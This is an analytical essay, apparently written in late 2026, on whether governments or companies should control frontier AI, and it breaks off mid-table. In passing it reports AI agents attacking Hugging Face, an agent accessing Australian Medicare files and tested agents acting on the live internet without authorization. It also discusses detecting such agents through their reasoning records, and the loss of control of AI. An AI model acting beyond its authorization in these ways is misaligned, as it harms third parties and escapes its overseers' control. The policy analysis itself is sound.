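A state in a race with another state has its own reason to hurry, though. The events of autumn 2026 were almost the opposite of what the premise would suggest. After the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed him within days. The US government could have made the companies slow down, but President Trump, by Wiblin's account, opposed both the slowdown and any binding regulation.

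Even so, the episode supports part of the premise. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, and companies that agree to slow down together may break competition law. Townhall, which is unsympathetic to the idea, reports that the industry had petitioned for an antitrust exemption. Only the state can grant one, or order every company to stop at once. Whether it uses these powers well depends on who is in office and what they want. Voters may want something different from the president. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans favour keeping AI safety rules even if they slow development.

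### How company self-governance has fared

The fifth premise compares two records, and the companies' is shorter. OpenAI's founders had put the company under a nonprofit board that could dismiss its chief executive. In November 2023 the board fired Altman. About 700 employees threatened to resign, and within five days the board had reinstated him and changed its own membership, as Dubach recounts. The board had the legal power to fire Altman, but it couldn't sustain the decision when the employees whose work gave the company its value opposed it.

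One failure at one company, shortly after its founders invented its structure, might not mean much. The United States replaced its first constitution, the Articles of Confederation, eight years after it took effect in 1781. If the companies had learned from 2023, their later record ought to be better.

Self-regulation by AI companies doesn't look much better. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to Aschenbrenner's former team, but it dissolved the team in May 2024, and Dubach considers the promise effectively void. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Because Anthropic had written the rule itself, it could change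 the rule when competition made it hard to keep. Aschenbrenner had expected commercial pressure to have this effect.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). A company that needs a week to discover what its agents have done is poorly placed to supervise itself. However, the failure was that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done, and a government project running the same agents might not have noticed any sooner.

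More than a thousand staff later criticised their own industry in a public letter, which is a limited check. Employees of a classified project would risk prosecution if such a letter revealed secrets.

### A record of more than two centuries

Aschenbrenner calls the other half of his comparison "simply a Burkean argument". Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician and writer, thought that long-lived institutions contain more practical wisdom than any one generation could work out, and that radical changes to them tend to cause unintended damage. On this reasoning, a dangerous power is safer under courts and elections that have restrained armies for generations than under something a start-up devised.

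Dubach draws the opposite conclusion from Burke. He says a follower of Burke would favour stronger governance inside companies, slower state involvement and several firms working in parallel. Moving an industry into secret facilities under accelerated executive command is the sort of upheaval Burke warned against. But superintelligence would be an upheaval whoever built it, and Aschenbrenner can reply that he would rather give a new task to an established institution than to a new one.

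Existing institutions were still partly working in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that in August a district judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of the company. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the majority looked at what Anthropic does to restrict Claude and considered its motives irrelevant. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its contractors from using it in defence work.

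These cases show that judges will hear a complaint against the Pentagon over AI and sometimes uphold it. Anthropic could bring its complaint because it was a separate company with a business to defend. In a national project, most objectors would be government employees or contractors, who would have a harder time getting to court.

The length of the record can also be turned into a number. The United States has gone about 237 years, from 1789 to 2026, without a successful coup against its national government. Suppose the risk of a coup is the same every year, call it *p*, and that one year's outcome has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through 237 years without a coup is then (1 − *p*)^237. For statisticians, a common cut-off is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

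(1 − *p*)^237 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/237 ≈ 1.3% a year

This shortcut is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It gives an upper bound. For a single best guess, Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed adding one to the number of events and two to the number of trials before dividing, which here gives 1/239, or about 0.4% a year. His rule assumes that we consider every value of *p* equally likely before seeing any evidence.

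Neither figure is very comforting over the life of an AI project. At 1.3% a year, the risk over ten years is about 12%, and at 0.4% it is about 4%. A clean record of 237 years is still compatible with a risk that few people would accept from a nuclear power station.

The figures also depend on what counts as a failure. Eleven states tried to leave the Union after Abraham Lincoln won the 1860 election, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. The Civil War wasn't a coup in the usual sense, because the Confederates didn't try to seize the government in Washington. But Aschenbrenner claims that American institutions settle struggles over power peacefully and within the law, and in 1861 they failed to do so.

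| What counts as a failure | Failures | Years | Laplace's estimate, per year | Upper bound, per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National coup, since 1789 | 0 | 237 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| National coup or civil war, since 1789 | 1 | 237 | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| National coup or civil war, since 1865 | 0 | 161 | 0.6% | 1.9% |

The rule of three works only when there have been no failures, so the upper bound in the second row uses 4.7 instead of 3. The third row treats the country after 1865 as a new system, which is defensible because constitutional amendments changed it so much, but starting the count just after a disaster also makes the record look better. The table leaves out local failures. The first row shows zero failures even though armed white supremacists overthrew the elected government of Wilmington, North Carolina, in 1898.

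A more serious weakness is the assumption that the risk stays the same. Aschenbrenner's first premise is that superintelligence will transform military power, and the more it does, the less reliable the 237-year record since 1789 would be as a guide to the years after it arrives. If the yearly risk rose tenfold from Laplace's 0.4%, the risk over a decade would be about 35%. Nobody knows the right multiplier, and it could be below one if AI made plots easier to detect.

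He partly answers this in an interview that Dubach quotes, where he says that American checks have also survived "crazy technological revolutions". Railways, the telegraph, aircraft and nuclear weapons all changed warfare without producing a coup, so the risk doesn't seem to rise sharply with every invention. But a would-be dictator still needed many people's help after each of these inventions, and advanced AI might remove that need.

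### Is a national project inevitable?

Aschenbrenner thinks his premises make the government's takeover close to certain. His precedent is March 2020, when American leaders who had been dismissing Covid-19 shut down the country within weeks and Congress spent more than a tenth of national income. He expects one or two frightening demonstrations of AI to prompt a similarly rapid response.

Governments have usually managed to control the military uses of a technology without owning the industry behind it. The US Air Force keeps the design of its stealth bombers secret, but it doesn't need to own the power stations and steelworks that its suppliers rely on. Explosives, computers and the internet have followed much the same pattern, in which the state is an important customer and guards the last few steps of production. Nuclear weapons are the exception. Adam Thierer observes in the R Street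 Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership.

The bomber comparison holds only if the secret final steps are the hard ones. If training the model costs billions, and fitting it with military tools takes a few engineers a few months, then guarding the tools protects very little. A government would have to control the weights, or the advanced chips needed to produce them. It could also act too late, after capable models and the chips to run them had spread too widely for anyone to collect.

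Aschenbrenner's forecast is also less drastic than it first sounds. He says the project needn't involve literal nationalisation and might resemble the Pentagon's relations with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This makes the prediction more plausible but harder to test, since the Pentagon already buys AI from private companies. His more specific forecasts are easier to compare with events:

| Forecast in June 2024 | Position at the end of 2026 |
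| --- | --- |
| The leading companies merge, more or less voluntarily | Six companies have signed a voluntary accord and remain separate |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | Dubach had found no such appropriation by May 2026 |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | The US has made separate deals with individual countries, and has loosened its controls on chip exports |
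| The core researchers move to a secure site by late 2026, 2027 or 2028 | They still work for their companies, with two years of the forecast left to run |

Dubach finds that Aschenbrenner predicted technology much better than politics, with most of his predictions about computing and energy having come true or being on course by May 2026. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell powerful AI chips to China in return for a 25% levy, whereas Aschenbrenner had expected the government to tightly restrict such technology. *The AI guys meet national security* had criticised him in 2024 for assuming that America's polarised politics and slow permit system would stop mattering by about 2027, and so far both still matter.

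One of the frightening demonstrations Aschenbrenner had in mind was AI "autonomously hacking critical systems". The attack on Hugging Face came close to that, and the government responded with the accord and a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. National security officials have prominent roles in the force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the head of the intelligence agencies leads it, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Hegseth among the members and a senior Pentagon official among the vice chairs. But its job is to write a report within 120 days. One question for it to consider is whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government.

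MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that Clayton calls the government "the cop on the beat" and wants it informed without "holding people back". This describes a fairly relaxed regulator. The administration has also not followed Aschenbrenner's advice about the Senate very closely. Senators held a confirmation hearing for Clayton in July, but it was for his intelligence post and took place before the task force existed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has complained that the task force lacks a strategy backed by congressional authorisation.

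CNA reports that at their December meeting with the task force, the six companies promised minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The new Congress could go further, but Wiblin counts about 250 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. A national project by 2028 remains possible, and a bad enough incident could quickly lead to one. At the end of 2026, though, the US government buys from the companies and supervises them leniently, but doesn't own them.

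### What follows if the premises are true

If all five premises are true, the state must be involved. Someone with public authority has to be able to overrule a chief executive, help guard the model weights and order every company to slow down at once. The premises don't establish that the state must build or own the AI. A regulator that could halt training, with intelligence agencies helping on security, would meet most of these needs. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model, in which companies keep developing AI under government regulation, might also do so.

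The premises also don't establish that the state's present institutions are good enough. The fifth premise is a comparison, and the better of two options may still be inadequate. Aschenbrenner partly admits this when he writes that "perhaps, nobody is up for this task" and defends the project as the only sane option. To show that these institutions are good enough, he would need to show that the agencies likely to take charge already have the competence, purpose and accountability for this job, and he doesn't try to. He writes that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how the project's checks and balances would work, and in his last footnote he asks readers how to make the project effective.

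## Whether governments understand what they would oversee

A government that wants to supervise a frontier developer must get access to its models, measure what they can do, judge the developer's argument that they are safe, and act before the models cause harm. Governments attempted all of this in 2026, with uneven results. Britain's testers measured models well but had no legal right to access them. The US government blocked two models with little attention to its own testers.

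### Getting access to the models

The main American arrangement is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to design a system of early access to powerful models: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks. Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking ability.

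The executive order binds the agencies but not the companies, and officials cannot use it to require a licence or approval. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could offer two days and still be taking part. An earlier outline gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) mentions reports that the administration considered mandatory reviews and then dropped them. A legal analysis on Mondaq points out that the government gains some influence over who else sees a model early, because developers can choose their trusted partners together with officials.

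The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing institute in the Commerce Department, fills part of that gap. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes voluntary agreements under which major developers let CAISI test unreleased models for biological, chemical and cyber risks.

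Officials finished the early-access framework in August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing that month. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that developers of open-source models were mostly absent from the preview. The White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the government asks to see or what it does with the results.

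Even a full 30 days to review a model before its release may come too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) argues that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests, and a review timed to a model's release could easily miss an event like that.

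The UK AI Security Institute also depends on AI companies inviting it to test their models. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* explains that the institute had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. The institute evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later in the year.

The European Commission is the exception, because the AI Act lets it demand a developer's documents. If the documents don't answer its questions, it can evaluate the model through its API or source code, or appoint outside experts to evaluate it. The Commission began in August 2026 with the least intrusive of these powers, written requests for information.

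### Measuring what a model can do

The UK institute's work on Mythos Preview shows how well a public body can understand the AI it would oversee. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and the institute published its results within about a week. It had been testing AI models' hacking skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. But each challenge tests a single skill, and a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute also built simulated networks. One of them, "The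 Last Ones", has 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos, with the results that Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports:

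| Simulated network | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Newer version, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones (a company's network) | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control systems) | Never finished | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |

These samples are small. Three successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. If both versions had a true success rate of 50% on The Last Ones, their results would still differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The rise from three to six is therefore weak evidence that the newer version was better. The Cooling Tower result is more informative, because one success is enough to prove that a model can complete a task.

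The institute also acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-defended company. But the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and the model was still improving when it reached the cap. An attacker willing to pay for more tokens could probably get further.

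Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound formidable, so an outside check was valuable. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison saw the evaluation as independent support for the company's claims.

Predicting progress has proved harder than measuring it. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, but by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Over a year, capabilities would grow almost threefold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, so any government plan based on the November estimate would have needed revising by spring.

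The institute has also had trouble controlling the agents it tests. In July 2026, agents took actions on the live internet that the testers had not authorized. Few governments have testers as experienced, so a newer agency shouldn't expect to contain such agents more easily.

### Judging a developer's case that its model is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and oil rigs have written them for decades. An AI developer might concede that its model can write malicious code, for example, but argue that its safeguards would block such requests and that its staff would notice anyone who bypassed the safeguards. Measuring the model's hacking ability would not show whether that argument is sound.

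One way to test a government's understanding of AI models is to see whether it can find weaknesses in their safeguards. Developers publish a report called a system card with each major model, and these reports sometimes credit outsiders who found weaknesses. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. This suggests that the UK institute is better at finding weaknesses, but the companies chose what to include, and CAISI may have shared findings privately. The administration has not let CAISI publish its assessments since June 2026.

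Testers can refute a developer's safety case by breaking the safeguards, but failing to break them doesn't prove the case is sound, because the testers may have lacked skill or time. To go further, they would need to know how the company trained the model, who can use it without safeguards, and how closely anyone monitors what it does. Stix and colleagues found a "significant information gap" about how companies use AI internally. They want companies to give selected government agencies details of a system's capabilities, test results and safety measures before using it in-house, perhaps in return for energy and help with security.

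The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case. Developers that have signed its code of practice, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promise to send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The Office then has the harder job of finding any flaws in that reasoning, which requires staff who could have written the report themselves.

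### Acting in time

The US government can act quickly. In 2026 it used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, had noted that the June order did not change export controls, and that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for those controls. A developer that volunteers its model for review may therefore be giving the government the evidence for a binding restriction.

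CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline, and CAISI's head reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. By Transformer's account, the tests had little effect on the decision to block the models. The decision came out of a contest for influence among the president's advisers, several business leaders and cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Blocking the models may have been right, but the government's technical experts seem to have had little to do with it.

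Other governments have learned of AI incidents too late to act. In September 2026 the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had gained access in June to files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI itself had found out only about a month before the government did.

A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under the EU's code, developers should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving one of their models within five days of learning of it. If Australia had enforced such a rule, its officials would have heard several weeks sooner, but the five days would still have started only when OpenAI noticed the breach.

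### Can a government buy competence?

Many officials think governments lack skilled staff mainly because they lack money. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that people who can test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for "tours of duty", FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports. Congress had given CAISI $10 million in each of the previous three fiscal years. A bill from the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would double that, though he thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million.

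The comparison with Britain supports him. CAISI had about $15 million to spend in 2026, including a government loan. Transformer puts the UK institute's funding at almost six times that amount and its staff at more than three times CAISI's. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* leaves out the loan and puts the US figure at about an eighth of the British one. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Britain has far fewer leading developers than the United States, but for that sum it has built a testing body whose findings leading developers publish in their own reports.

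But CAISI's worst difficulties have been changes to its leadership and name, which a larger budget would not have prevented. Even on its small budget it had employed Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer counts its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the Associated Press reports that the office has had no permanent leader since. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* recounts that the office began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and lost the word "safety" in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Obernolte's bill might help more than a larger budget by writing the office into law, which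 would make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of.

The opposing argument is that a state cannot check companies it depends on for staff, data and disclosure. Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at frontier developers, and many will want to return. A tester on a two-year term has some reason not to antagonize the company that might hire her next. But former insiders also know where problems are likely to be, and Burns's removal suggests that a background at one developer can lose someone a government job as well as help them get it.

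Governments' dependence on the companies for access to models is a more serious problem. American road safety officials buy new cars from dealers, crash them and publish the results, but a testing institute can't buy an unreleased model. It can test only the version the developer provides, for as long as the developer allows, and if it causes too much trouble it may not get the next one. Paying testers more wouldn't change this, but a law requiring developers to give access could, as the EU's has.

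Governments can't use money or law to make a company disclose what it doesn't know. In both the Medicare case and the attack on Hugging Face, the developer learned only afterwards what its agents had done. A government would need its own way to detect such events, or would have to require companies to keep records good enough for others to detect them. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that such detection has some promise, because AI agents reason in text and automatically leave records, which other AI systems could in principle search for suspicious behaviour far faster than human inspectors could.

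### How well the US government knows its own AI

Agencies also need to understand the AI they use themselves, and the evidence is not encouraging. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in December 2023 that 20 civilian agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but that 15 of the lists contained gaps or errors. That month it also found that the Department of Defense had not worked out which employees counted as its AI workforce, so it could not assess what skills it lacked. In July 2025 GAO reported that uses of generative AI at 11 agencies had grown from 32 to 282 in a year.

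These audits examined record-keeping and planning more than technical skill, and they predate the models of 2026. An agency with an untidy list of its AI systems might still employ excellent engineers, but the department most likely to lead a national project could not tell its auditors how many it had. Congress may also find it hard to follow up on this gap. Forethought argues that legislatures often lack the access and expertise to examine AI in military and intelligence work, and wants GAO to have more capacity to audit it.

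A national project would solve the problem of access, because the state would have the models from the start. But it would need far more skilled people than a testing institute does. The UK institute can leave developers to repair the flaws it finds in their safeguards, while a government that built the model would have to repair them itself. It would probably hire the engineers who now work for the companies.

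## Whether a security agency's aims match the public's

A government that hired the companies' engineers would gain their skills, but it would also decide how they are used. If the army or an intelligence agency ran the project, the engineers would work for an organisation whose main task is to stay ahead of foreign rivals. Critics worry about this priority even if the officials in charge are honest and able.

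Some argue that a security agency may accept more risk from AI than the people it protects would choose for themselves. They reason that governments judge the agency by how well it does against the country's rivals. It therefore gives less weight to dangers that threaten everyone, such as losing control of an AI system, because those don't put it behind anyone. When it hurries, rival states hurry too, and the work becomes more dangerous on all sides.

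### What security agencies try to achieve

The Pentagon's stated aims fit the first step. On 13 November 2026 it renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Cameron Stanley, who leads the Pentagon's AI work, said the office would use the technology "to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain", according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. A slogan is weak evidence of how officials would weigh a particular risk, but staff can learn from it what will count as success.

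Defenders of the military can reply that its strength benefits the public. An army that deters an invasion protects every citizen, including those who would rather spend the money on hospitals. As long as the main danger comes from abroad, an agency that pursues advantage does what most people want. Its aims can differ from the public's when the danger comes from the agency's own project.

Craig Martell, the first head of the office that Stanley's department has just renamed, doubts that AI should serve such a narrow aim. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) compare the Manhattan Project with the Apollo programme. Each took about 0.4% of US national income a year, but Apollo was public and civilian, and people found many other uses for its technology. Chessen and Martell want an AGI programme on the Apollo model, with work on education,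 health care and cyber defence as well as weapons. They also fear that secret military development would make people suspicious of AI in general. By their count, nuclear power has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but it lost public trust partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons.

Civilian leadership can broaden a project's aims without removing the pressure to hurry, which makes Apollo a less reassuring model than its proponents suggest. NASA was racing to reach the Moon before the Soviet Union and before the end of the decade. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a launch-pad test when fire broke out in a cabin that NASA had filled with pure oxygen.

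### Which risks an agency takes seriously

Armed forces can be extremely careful. After the submarine USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, killing all 129 people aboard, the US Navy began SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documented proof that every part keeping the sea out will hold. The Navy has lost only one submarine since then, in 1968, which it had not fully certified under the programme. An organisation with such habits might handle a dangerous AI model better than a company trying to release a product.

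The US Navy itself loses a crew and an expensive ship if it neglects submarine safety. In the 1960s, the US Air Force took a risk that fell partly on outsiders. It kept bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all. One crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered plutonium. The Air Force had accepted this danger to Spanish villagers and Greenlanders for the sake of deterrence, and it ended the flights only after the second crash. Losing control of an advanced AI system would be more like these crashes than like the loss of a submarine, since most of the victims would be outsiders.

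An invented example shows how an able and honest agency could still choose badly by the public's standards. Suppose a project can deploy a powerful model now or wait six months, and everyone accepts these estimates:

| Choice | Chance of beating the rival | Chance of a disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploy now | 80% | 5% |
| Wait six months | 60% | 1% |

If deploying an AI system now adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning the race and four to the chance of a disaster, deployment is worthwhile only to someone who thinks a disaster would be less than five times as bad as losing (20 ÷ 4 = 5). Officials whose job is to win might well think so. A parent who expects the disaster to kill everyone might consider it a hundred times as bad. They would disagree about deployment even if they agreed on the facts, so hiring better testers wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

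The public could be more reckless than the generals if it feared foreign domination more, but the poll on safety rules that Wiblin cites suggests otherwise.

The calculation also changes if the rival responds by hurrying too. Suppose deploying now then adds only four percentage points to the chance of winning. The threshold drops from five to one, so anyone who thinks a disaster is worse than losing should wait.

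### Whether one country's race speeds up another's

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and every government knew this, China would have as much to fear from an American lead as the United States has from a Chinese one, and might attack before the Americans finished. Racing would also leave both sides less time to learn how to control what they were building. Even if one side won without a war or a loss of control, its government would gain enough power to threaten its own country's democracy.

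They describe the situation as a trust dilemma, which people easily confuse with the better-known prisoner's dilemma. The difference is in how a state ranks the first two outcomes:

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both states hold back | Second best | Best |
| It races and its rival holds back | Best | Second best |
| Both race | Third best | Third best |
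| It holds back and its rival races | Worst | Worst |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, while in a trust dilemma it does better by holding back if it is confident that its rival will too. Inspections and reliable intelligence are very valuable in a trust dilemma because they can provide that confidence. Officials who count every advantage over a rival as a gain will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma even when they are in a trust dilemma.

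Rivals may race even if the United States holds back. China's leaders might believe that they can control superintelligence, in which case they would most prefer to race alone, and American restraint would give them the lead. Katzke and Futerman's argument works only if leaders on both sides come to share their view of the danger. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, doesn't appear to share it. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*, he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" and that being first would help the country deal with the risks.

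In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predict a third response, sabotage. They expect a state that saw its rival nearing a monopoly on superintelligence to attack the project. It could start by spying, then hack the training runs and finally bomb the data centres, which are too large to hide from satellites. The three men call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think an American Manhattan Project would invite this kind of attack.

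The plan still gives security agencies a large role. Spies would watch foreign projects, and the government would keep advanced chips from terrorists and build up its own chip industry. In this role, an agency that seeks advantage could protect everyone by making a one-sided bid for dominance too risky to try. But the plan depends on each state judging correctly how close the other is to dominance, and on both stopping at limited sabotage. If either misjudges the other, the plan could start the war it is meant to prevent.

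Chessen and Martell add that the United States might not win, because a contest of enormous construction projects would suit China. China planned to build 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035 and, by their figures, is expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.

### Mistaken beliefs about the enemy

A government can also race against a rival that has dropped out. *The Tragedy of the Einstein Letter and the Gaither Report*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two such cases. The first began in August 1939, when Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilárd urged President Roosevelt to begin atomic research because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1942 Germany decided against a serious attempt. Its experts thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms industry needed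 the materials and workers. Six months later, the first controlled chain reaction took place in Chicago. The Americans finished the bomb after Germany had surrendered and used it against Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

The other case began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the first satellite. That November the Gaither Report, written for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap". The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred long-range missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about 40.

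The missile gap is the better evidence about security agencies' aims. The Air Force, which stood to receive most of the new missiles, tended to give the highest estimates of the Soviet missile force, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave lower ones. This could happen without anyone lying, as long as analysts read uncertain evidence in the way that suited their service. But security agencies also corrected the overestimate, mainly with photographs from a secret satellite run by the CIA and the Air Force.

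The essay estimates that the first race brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps ten years and the second brought long-range missiles forward by about five. These are guesses, and the essay picks out races that turned out to be unnecessary. It acknowledges that governments also underestimated their rivals. The Americans, for example, believed the Soviets would need a decade to build a bomb, but they needed four years, with the help of spies in the Manhattan Project. Starting atomic research in 1939 was reasonable, because nobody could rule out a German bomb and the consequences of being wrong would have been terrible. It is harder to defend continuing at full speed without finding out whether Germany was still trying.

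China is certainly building advanced AI, but American officials could still be wrong about how fast it is moving or what it wants. President Trump told industry executives on 29 September 2026, "We have a very big lead," according to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*. If he is right, the United States could use some of that lead to work on safety. Outsiders would struggle to test such claims if the evidence were secret, a danger that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo has stressed.

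### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic in 2026 shows how a security agency reacted when a supplier tried to limit what the agency could do. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it began to press Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions, keeping only those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

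Dario Amodei argued that the limit on surveillance was needed because AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen, and the limit on lethal decisions because Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with them. On 24 February 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth told him his concerns were "understandable" but gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms or face either the supply chain designation or the Defense Production Act.

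Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formalized the designation under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "we are very close here".

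On 9 March Anthropic sued in California under one law and in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, under the other. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The two courts' final rulings, issued a month apart, reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this was possible because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently.

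| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
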